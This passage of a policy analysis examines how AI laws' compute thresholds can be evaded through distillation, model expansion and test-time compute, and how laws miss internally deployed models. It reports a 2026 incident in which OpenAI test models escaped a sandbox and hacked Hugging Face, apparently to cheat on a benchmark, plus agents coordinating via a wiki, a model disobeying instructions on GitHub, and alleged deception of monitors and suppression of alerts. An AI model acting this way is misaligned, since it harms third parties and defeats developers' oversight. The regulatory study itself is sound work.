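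Heim and Koessler would nevertheless leave fine-tuning out of the compute count. They argued in 2024 that it was usually around 1% of the total, that scaling laws describe only the main run, and that downstream companies would have to remeasure after every adjustment. The argument about size has since weakened. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that reinforcement learning had become more important relative to the main run, which favours California's decision to count it.

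### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Kickstarting is similar, except that the student may outperform its teacher. Reincarnation reuses previously trained agents to speed up reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods together can cut the necessary training compute by up to about a factor of ten.

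The tenfold reduction in computation is best read as a round number within a wide range. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary models with 60% less computation, a 2.5-fold reduction, while the developers of a model called MiniMA used one-fiftieth of the computation its teacher needed. Other results concern model size rather than computation. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher.

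It is large enough to change who the law covers. Take a student trained with 3 × 10^25 operations from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26. The student is outside a rule set at 10^26. If officials assume that learning from a teacher saved a factor of ten, they count the student as 3 × 10^26, and it is inside. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two possible rules. A law could lower its threshold tenfold for models made this way, which has the same effect as multiplying the student's total by ten, or it could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold. Both would catch this student, but they disagree about others:

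| Student's training | Teacher's training | Ordinary 10^26 threshold | Threshold lowered tenfold | Covers students of covered teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Outside | Inside | Outside |

A rule based on the teacher's size would cover a hobbyist who trains a toy model on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot. Lowering the threshold avoids that, but it treats every student as if it got the full saving, even if the teacher was too weak to teach it much.

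None of the three states has adopted either rule. SB 53 counts "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but a student usually has its own weights and is trained only on the teacher's answers, so it is hard to call it a modified teacher. The EU comes slightly closer. A recital to the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) includes "synthetic data generation" in the training total, which suggests that the operations used to generate the teacher's answers count, but not the much larger number used to train the teacher. A teacher with a trillion weights would use very roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to generate a trillion tokens, or fragments of words. That could push a student just below the European threshold over it, but would rarely matter otherwise.

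The EU could also cover a small student model by using benchmarks and other technical tools, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out. The American definitions include no such alternative.

New York's original RAISE Act applied to models distilled from frontier models as well as to the frontier models themselves, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The amendments of March 2026 removed the clause on distilled models. Illinois did not adopt it, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives also uses California's definition. New York's act takes effect only in January 2027, so there is no record yet of the deletion's effects. But the old clause described models like the student in the worked example, which no American frontier law will now cover.

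Pistillo and Villalobos also consider a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. California's law still covers this developer, because its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has trained such a teacher, released or not. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that whether the state would find out depends on how thoroughly regulators verify the compute that developers report and whether they look for unreleased models.

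### Enlarging a smaller model

A developer can also use model expansion, which means training a small model, adding untrained parameters to it and training the enlarged version. The large model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving in training compute at between 20% and 76%. The 76% figure comes from a small image model. The same method saved 39% and 60% on two small language models, so the middle of the range is a better guide for a chatbot.

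Suppose that expanding a smaller model saves half the operations needed to train a model from scratch. Instead of using 1.8 × 10^26 operations, a developer trains a small model with 10^25, enlarges it, and trains the result with another 8 × 10^25. California counts both stages, because enlarging a model is surely a material modification. The total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold of 10^26, so the model isn't covered. Counting both stages prevents the developer from hiding operations it performed, but no current threshold accounts for the operations saved by expansion. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or set it at 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings.

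This route seems less worrying than distillation. Halving the compute matters only to a developer whose model would otherwise have exceeded the threshold by less than a factor of two, and such a developer needs nearly as much hardware as a covered one.

### More computation at the time of use

A finished model can perform better if it works longer on each question. For example, it can write out its reasoning step by step, or produce a hundred answers and have a checking program pick the best. On one mathematics benchmark, generating ten times as many answers helped about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

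Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace about a hundredfold difference in training. The gains generally level off there, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times the usual computation can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training. These are by far the largest savings of the four. A model trained with 10^24 operations, given a thousand times the usual computation for each answer, would perform like one trained with 10^26. It would still count as a 10^24 model under EU and California law, since neither total includes computation used after training. Of the technical defences of the EU's threshold that *Beyond Training* reviews, even the most detailed covers only training and treats enforcement at the time of use as an open problem.

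Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra computation into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. This would be much harder to administer than the other corrections. The user often decides how long a model works on a question, possibly after the model's release, so the developer would no longer know in advance whether the law applied. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, hundreds of models were already above 10^23 operations, and any of them might qualify if somebody used enough computation on its answers.

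They suggest that cost may limit the problem, because a company that evades the threshold in this way pays again each time a customer asks a question. Cost is a weaker limit on an attacker who needs a model to find one flaw in one hospital's network, and who can afford to let it run for a week, than on a company with millions of customers. In the same passage from January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* lists computation at the time of use among the factors that have grown in importance, so developers evidently find it worth the cost for legitimate purposes.

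Users can add capability with little computation. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives the example of a model with a long context window, which accepts whole books as part of a question. Someone could supply sensitive biological data this way without changing the model's total training compute. She also describes systems in which several models pass work to each other. Each model may be unimpressive on its own, and the policies she reviewed did not specify whether to add up the models' training compute.

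### Specialised biological models

Some models may be hazardous without any of these methods, because training a model in their field takes little compute. Heim and Koessler distinguish two kinds of biological model. Biological tools do a single task; AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts protein structures. Biology-focused language models, such as ESM3, learn from large amounts of biological sequence data and have many uses. Heim and Koessler report that training the single-purpose tools generally takes about one-hundredth of the compute needed for general-purpose models.

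A biological tool trained with 10^24 operations is therefore large for its kind, but it is at only a hundredth of the American threshold. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold would probably not cover it, because the state laws and the EU's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. So a developer could build such a tool to make viruses more infectious without being subject to any of the four laws.

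Biden's executive order did try to cover these models, with a threshold of 10^23 operations for those trained primarily on biological sequences. According to Hooker, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten of it, but they did not seem to pose a distinctly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Hooker names two models with biological capabilities, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that the order would probably have treated as general-purpose for this reason and subjected to a threshold a thousand times higher.

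Heim and Koessler also doubt that compute thresholds suit biological tools. Data quality matters much more for these tools, researchers have not established reliable scaling laws for them, and many organisations could afford to train one. A law based on compute therefore has no good way to pick out a dangerous biological tool. These points don't prove that current tools are dangerous, and Hooker's evidence about the models above 10^23 is mild evidence that they are not.

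### Too many models above the threshold

A fixed threshold will also cover a growing number of models that give little cause for alarm. The first model estimated to have passed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation, first estimated the size of the largest future training runs from trends in investment, hardware prices and run length. It then assumed that the sizes of other runs, relative to the largest, would be distributed much as they had been in the past.

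The projection ranges from about 10 models in 2027 if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms, and from 61 to 528 in 2030. Epoch AI counts a model and its fine-tuned variants once, so DeepSeek-R1 and the DeepSeek-V3 model it came from are a single entry. It also includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or among the best at something. A regulator that had to examine every variant would face a longer list. However, one company may train a dozen models, so the number of regulated companies should grow more slowly than the number of models. The lower European threshold already covers a larger group, and Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 operations or more.

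Most of the models above 10^26 operations in 2030 will be ordinary by that year's standards. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, there are 235 of them in total, but only about 11 models released that year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls the burden on the rest a "compliance tax" and wants Congress to require a definition based on relevant capabilities that officials would update regularly. The EU already provides some relief by letting the provider of a model above 10^25 operations argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. That argument is much easier to make once the model has been tested than before it is trained.

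The number of models is a reason to raise the threshold, while distillation and better algorithms are reasons to lower it. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several performance measures. A percentile would keep the list manageable, but a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2030, when hundreds of larger models may have pushed it down the ranking.

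### Whether a first filter is enough

Hooker concludes that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence concerns small models that overtook large ones. Over about two years, the best scores on a public leaderboard for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77%. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. She adds that no government had justified its choice of threshold, and that two models trained with the same amount of compute get the same treatment even if only one has had safety training.

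These comparisons are a little less damaging than they look, because they are mostly of parameter counts, while the laws count operations. Training a small model on a huge amount of text can take more operations than training a large model briefly. Still, much of the improvement came from better data and methods, which do weaken the link between compute and capability.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. They agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but they want to use it only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. Tests of what a model can do would then determine the necessary precautions. Most AI rules, including those on discrimination and privacy, would not depend on compute. They also distinguish algorithmic progress from evading the threshold. Algorithms improve gradually for everyone, but a developer that trains with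 less compute, using the same algorithm, gets a worse model. They thought improvements after training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations, partly because some of these improvements work better on larger models.

That last expectation, from 2024, fits poorly with Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate that extra computation at the time of use can make up for a hundredfold difference in training computation. Heim and Koessler did allow for some improvement, and suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. Lowering 10^26 tenfold gives 10^25, the European threshold, which would cover the student model in the worked example without a separate rule on distillation.

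Their reply is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, since a developer that has to test one loses only some time and money. It is much less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because a first filter helps only with the models it selects. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require anyone to examine a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever it can do. In the EU, the Commission can classify a smaller model by its capabilities, but only after someone notices it.

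## Harm before a model is released

Many legal duties begin only when someone outside the company gets access to a model, so even a model far above every compute threshold can go months without being covered. That timing suits most products, such as toasters, which don't endanger the public while they are still in the factory. But an AI model with an internet connection can cause harm from inside the laboratory before it is released.

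*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the problem to product law, which assumes that development ends before deployment begins and that the risk comes from customers' use. The paper defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system already does useful work, often with fewer safeguards than the public version. Companies run "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and a company may let a model edit its code or start training runs. This stage can last a long time. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

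Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the laws. It is unclear whether the laws cover internal deployment. They assess systems at fixed points, although the systems keep changing. Regulators also lack the information to know which internal systems exist. An incident in July 2026 tested the laws on all three gaps.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing several models on a benchmark of hacking ability, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. It had weakened the models' refusals for the test. According to the company's account, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the models left a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the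 test. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

In its later technical report, OpenAI stated that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Lawfare). There is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the damage came close to $1 billion.

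Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three similar incidents, in which Claude models had entered the production systems of outside organisations. The models were supposed to be in secure test environments, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. An OpenAI spokesperson has since said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge.

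### What the American states require before release

Only California's SB 53 was in force in July. Training triggers the act, so it does not matter that the model was unreleased. OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer under the act, and was one before the test began.

But several of the act's duties depend on release. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, and a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. A large frontier developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight, and the developer must review its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally".

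Neither act defines "extensively" or specifies whether it depends on the number of people, the length of time or the share of the work. Suppose a company gives a new model to 40 engineers for three weeks, and they use it to write a tenth of their code. The company itself makes the first judgment about whether that use is extensive.

The summaries of internal risk that these developers send the state are also a weak check. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that they go confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, where a single AI Science Advisor reviews them. The act sets no minimum standard for their content, and nobody in the state government can order a company to change its practices based on one. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies opposed this and legislators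 dropped the requirement. New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations once the RAISE Act takes effect, and could in theory specify what the reports must contain.

The Hugging Face intrusion probably did not count as a critical safety incident under California law. Mackenzie Arnold, a commentator on AI law quoted in Transformer, called it perhaps "the most striking AI security incident to date" but concluded that it seemingly would not be reportable under any of the three state laws. The definitions support this conclusion, because the attack fell far short of the required deaths or property damage, and the categories for stolen weights and loss of control require an injury.

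Deception of the developer is the only category left, and it is harder to rule out. Escaping from a test environment may involve no deception. But the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception might not help OpenAI, since this test was designed to measure hacking.

Even the description "loss of control" is disputed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in the Common Dreams article that people are mistaking a badly specified goal for autonomy, because OpenAI had directed the models to do well on the test and given them the tools. If a court agreed with her, an injury caused by such an attack might still fall outside the loss-of-control category.

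### What European law covers

The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, so whether it applies depends on several provisions that lawyers read differently. The act distinguishes models from systems. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) explains that adding components such as a user interface turns a model into a system. Under Article 2(1)(a), the act applies to providers who place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market.

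Article 3(11) of the act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use to a deployer, meaning whoever will operate it, or "for own use in the Union". Pistillo takes "supply" to mean making available, and on that reading a company puts a system into service when it gives its own staff access. Because that use must be "in the Union", the definition may not cover a company whose engineers all work in San Francisco. For such cases, Pistillo notes that the act also covers deployers located in the EU and systems whose output is used there. The act might therefore apply if an engineer in Paris relied on code that the model had written in California.

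A provider **places a model on the market** when it first makes the model available on the EU market. An opponent of coverage can argue that the drafters deliberately left "putting into service" out of the clause on general-purpose models, so using such a model only in-house does not trigger the rules for models. Apollo Research finds this unpersuasive because companies usually connect a model to tools and give it permissions, which makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

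**The exception for internal processes.** Recital 97 also contains the best argument against coverage. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the obligations for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. But according to the law firm Freshfields, the examples of placing a model on the market in the Commission's guidelines include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

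Whether the exception applies depends on what the company does with the model. If the legal department uses it to summarise old contracts, the exception probably applies. If the personnel department uses it to reject job applicants in Berlin, the model affects their rights and the exception does not apply. Software development is harder to judge. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and a company in that position would struggle to argue that the work is inessential to the products it sells. It might have a better argument for a model that only helps to design future models, because no customer depends on those yet.

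**Article 2(6)** excludes systems and models that a company has specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". AI companies could try to claim this exemption for their automated research. Kwon and Casper, drawing on Apollo Research's analysis, think that it protects things like models built with deliberate flaws for safety researchers to study, and that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify. The word "sole" also makes the exemption hard to claim for a general-purpose model that handles legal work and software as well as research. Pistillo nevertheless singles out this exemption as particularly complex.

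Article 2(8) of the act exempts research, testing and development activity on a system or model before a provider places it on the market or puts it into service. A broad reading would exempt everything that happens before public release. Apollo Research reads the exemption as ending at the first deployment, whether internal or external. On this reading, a company may experiment freely, but the act begins to apply when staff start using the model for real work.

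Pistillo concludes that these provisions are consistent, and that the act covers internal deployment but not systems built solely for science or earlier testing. He still calls the question open. Andrš similarly writes in Lawfare that the act may cover models that are never released publicly, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. She considers the question especially important if AI systems begin to create new versions of themselves, since a company could do that work without releasing anything.

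### Applying the European rules to the July test

Even Apollo Research's broad reading does not settle whether the act covers the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was testing its models and Article 2(8) exempts testing before deployment. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore think the act does not apply to such incidents.

The exemption for activity before market entry may not apply, but the arguments against it depend on facts or interpretations that nobody has established. OpenAI's staff may already have been using the research model for their work, in which case the company had arguably put it into service before the test. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been on the European market by then. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two models as unreleased. If Sol was on sale in the EU, the exemption no longer covered it, although OpenAI could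 argue that a version with weakened refusals was a different model.

A Commission official has suggested the third way. Hardwareluxx, citing a Euronews report, says the official believes the act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. But the exemption in Article 2(8) depends on when an activity takes place and contains nothing about its effects. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a lawyer could argue that the test became real-world testing when the models reached another company's servers. However, that would stretch a provision that seems to be meant for planned trials.

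Pistillo notes that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market. If OpenAI later sold the research model in Europe, its conduct during the July test could fall within that duty. If it never sold the model or put it into service, the same conduct might have no legal significance under the act. A company can hardly comply during a test with a duty that depends on what it decides a year later.

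If the act did apply, the intrusion would more likely be reportable under EU rules than under California's. The act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which might cover an intrusion that exposed personal data. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the act's requirements, goes further on cybersecurity. Kwon and Casper read it as requiring signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories.

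### Systems that change between assessments

If a law covers a model before its release, the developer has to assess it, and Kwon and Casper's second gap concerns the timing of that assessment. A company that sells a model tends to keep each version stable because customers depend on it. Inside the company, engineers can fine-tune a model every day, connect it to new tools and split it into variants for different teams, so there may be no single day on which an experiment becomes a deployment.

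Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and modifies it every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. If a system improved by a hypothetical 1% each working day, it would be about 82% better after 60 working days (1.01^60 ≈ 1.82), which is roughly the time between two of California's quarterly summaries.

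The European Code addresses this more directly by calling for new evaluations when a model gets more tools or more computation at the time of use, without waiting for a scheduled date. But a provider must act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the changes have "materially undermined" its previous safety justification, and the provider itself makes that judgment. California and New York similarly let developers write their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure.

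### What regulators can find out

The third gap is that a regulator needs to know a system's training compute, capabilities and uses to decide whether the law covers it, but often has no power to demand those facts until the law does cover it. Users, journalists and competitors can notice problems with a public model, but they may not know an internal model exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit their trial plans before the trials begin.

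In 2026, Hugging Face learned of the intrusion because the models had entered its systems. Four outside researchers uncovered another case, in which thousands of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) identified themselves as OpenAI systems and used a German wiki as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) gives the researchers' count of 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. In both cases the models left traces on somebody else's computers. An unreleased OpenAI model also disobeyed instructions by posting its test results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the public did not hear about it for at least ten weeks, according to Transformer. If a model misbehaved without affecting anything outside the company, the public might never find out.

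The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, has all three gaps. It would direct officials to evaluate advanced systems for scheming and loss of control, which can arise inside a developer's own offices. Every covered developer would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights if the Department of Energy asked. But the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", and it bans only deployment without compliance. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could breach the duty to take part and use a powerful system internally for years, undetected unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system. The ban would not have applied in July, because OpenAI had not released its research model to anyone.

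Kwon and Casper compare four frameworks, using the texts as they stood in January 2026.

| Framework | Coverage of internal deployment | When the developer must look again | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probable, when a company puts a system containing the model into service for its own use | When capabilities change materially, in the provider's judgment | A high-level safety framework and incident reports; detailed model reports only once a model is on the market |
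| California SB 53 | Explicit, but "extensive" use has no definition | Each quarter for internal-risk summaries and each year for the framework | Confidential summaries, incident reports and warnings from protected employees; no register of developers |
| New York RAISE Act | As California, for models with a link to New York | As California | As California, with a register of large developers but no protection for employees who report dangers |
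| Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Duty to take part, but no enforcement unless the system leaves the company | Before external release | Code, data and weights on request, if officials know whom to ask |

Officials would learn from New York's register which companies to watch, but not what systems those companies run internally or how capable those systems are.

### How officials have responded

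OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This shows communication worked, but not that either company thought it was legally required to report. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only on 2 August, after the intrusion.

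The AI Office used that power within the month, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned the safety, security and outside evaluation of models, and the Commission has not named the recipients. Another set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Some press reports apply the figure of 30 to the safety requests, which makes the inquiry into dangerous models look larger than it may be.

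In early September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German wiki, but would not give the report's date. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has defended the act by saying that its rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab 48. That answers the objection about early development only for models within the act's scope.

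California has relied on much older law. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable", and that its conduct was a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. Neither article mentions SB 53. Nuisance and unfair competition law does not depend on a compute threshold, a model's release or a count of deaths, so it can apply to a harmful test. But it is far less precise, and in this case the state sued four months after the intrusion.

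The complaint may still matter for SB 53. Boone quotes its allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", and says it also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts. This behavior is closer to the act's deception category than the Hugging Face intrusion is, although the state would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

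On 4 September, without waiting for amendments, the legislators behind the three state laws asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the pact would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

### The argument for leaving research alone

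Research exemptions exist for good reasons. To learn whether a model can hack, a developer has to let it try, and may have to weaken its refusals first. If every such test required heavy paperwork or created legal risk, some developers would test less. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that strict rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. They also point out that the same work session can be both research and ordinary business use, so any line between the two will be partly arbitrary.

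A broad rule is a greater risk to small research groups than to OpenAI. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* warns academics that even a demonstration on a website may count as an AI system under European law. A university team with no lawyer could become subject to regulation by showing its results to colleagues.

There is also some evidence that companies act when no law requires it. After the GitHub episode, OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, recorded its misbehaviour and brought it back with better safeguards. But OpenAI also decided when to tell the public, which seriously limits how much others can rely on such restraint.

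The argument for regulating research lightly is strongest when researchers' mistakes stay in the laboratory. Writing in Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the Hugging Face intrusion to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board. An exemption for research need not cover such damage.

OpenAI now accepts part of this argument. In a statement reported in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asks California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. The monitoring would look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the July test without restricting what researchers ask a model to do inside a secure environment. It would not cover a model that quietly altered its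 own developer's experiments, because no third party's systems would be involved.

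## Covering the company or the use instead of the training run

The laws that might have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion impose duties tied to particular models, so lawyers had to ask whether a given model was large enough, whether anyone had released it and whether the company was still testing it. Legislators could avoid many of those questions by covering the company that builds the models, whatever it is doing with them. Alternatively, they could regulate only how people use the finished system.

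### A trigger based on spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Research counts if it aims at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning or adaptability at least comparable to typical human cognition. This is sample wording, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computation. The paper estimates that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

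One reason for covering the company is that training compute is getting harder to define. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice? If a model keeps learning after its release, does all the computation it performs count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a smaller model, is the smaller model covered because the first one was? Each question has several defensible answers, and two states with the same threshold could choose different ones.

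Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Neither is very alarming alone, but someone could connect them. A law that examines frontier models one at a time could miss the combination, and the weaker model might be too small for the law to cover.

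Covering the company also makes the definition of a new model less important. Under the proposal, a covered company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose major decisions likely to greatly increase capability or create a risk of severe harm. OpenAI would have had to include its unreleased research model in such reports whether or not it had legally deployed the model.

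However, a spending trigger is also hard to define. "Comparable to typical human cognition" is much vaguer than a number of operations, and accountants would have to divide the cost of chips used for both research and serving customers. A company could also split its research among several subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. This is a good answer for companies that are already closely watched, but a weaker one for those that are not.

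### What the terms mean in finance

Financial regulation has long distinguished between activities and entities, though with a slightly different meaning. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, classify rules by what they constrain. An activity-based rule, such as a limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, constrains one activity by itself. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within a firm. Minimum capital requirements are an example, because they tie how a bank funds itself to the riskiness of its lending.

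A bank can make only sensible loans and still collapse if it funds thirty-year mortgages with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. The danger comes from combining the two, so a rule about mortgages alone would miss it. Borio and colleagues conclude that activity-based rules work better when an activity can fail even though the firms performing it do not, and when regulators can constrain that activity without looking at the rest of the firm. Entity-based rules work better when a firm's failure would cause its activities to fail too. Regulators can also use both, which Borio and colleagues call a "belt-and-braces approach".

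Under this classification, the $1 billion trigger does not make a law entity-based, because a legislature could cover only the biggest spenders and still regulate them one model at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the duties to concern the whole company, and their example of the two models resembles the bank with sensible loans and deposits that could be withdrawn quickly. But a small company's model that gives expert help with a nerve agent is dangerous by itself, so the comparison with banking gives little reason to wait until the company is large before regulating it.

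Ball and Ramakrishnan draw a second comparison, with medicines. Drug regulators approve individual products, because a pill seldom becomes riskier through anything the manufacturer does after making it. By contrast, a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking, since developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate them. The banking comparison fits models that customers use through the developer's servers. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is more like a pill, because the developer can no longer monitor or correct the copies.

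### Who a spending trigger leaves out

Ball and Ramakrishnan take under-inclusion more seriously than evasion. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no "very good answer" to this. They suggest a second entity-based regime if only a manageable number of firms hold such models, but doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They most confidently support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models. They maintain that the largest developers would still need their own rules.

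Biological tools that cost a hundredth as much to train as general-purpose models would fall far below the $1 billion threshold, as would most distilled models made by small companies. A company that spent $900 million a year for three years would never be covered, despite spending $2.7 billion in total. New entrants are less of a problem, because the words "plans to spend" would cover a well-funded newcomer in its first year. Spending is a better measure than revenue here, because a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year and sells nothing would never become a "large" developer under the three state laws, which require $500 million in revenue.

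People who hold copies of a model are harder to cover with a spending trigger. A law could require a large developer to guard its weights, but someone who stole them, or who downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards, would have spent almost nothing on research. The trigger would help officials supervise the places where new capabilities first appear, but it would give them little control over how those capabilities spread.

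### Covering the use

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses. Its Annex III lists these uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, however little computation went into training it. Similar duties apply to AI used as a safety component in products that already need outside safety checks. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

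Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

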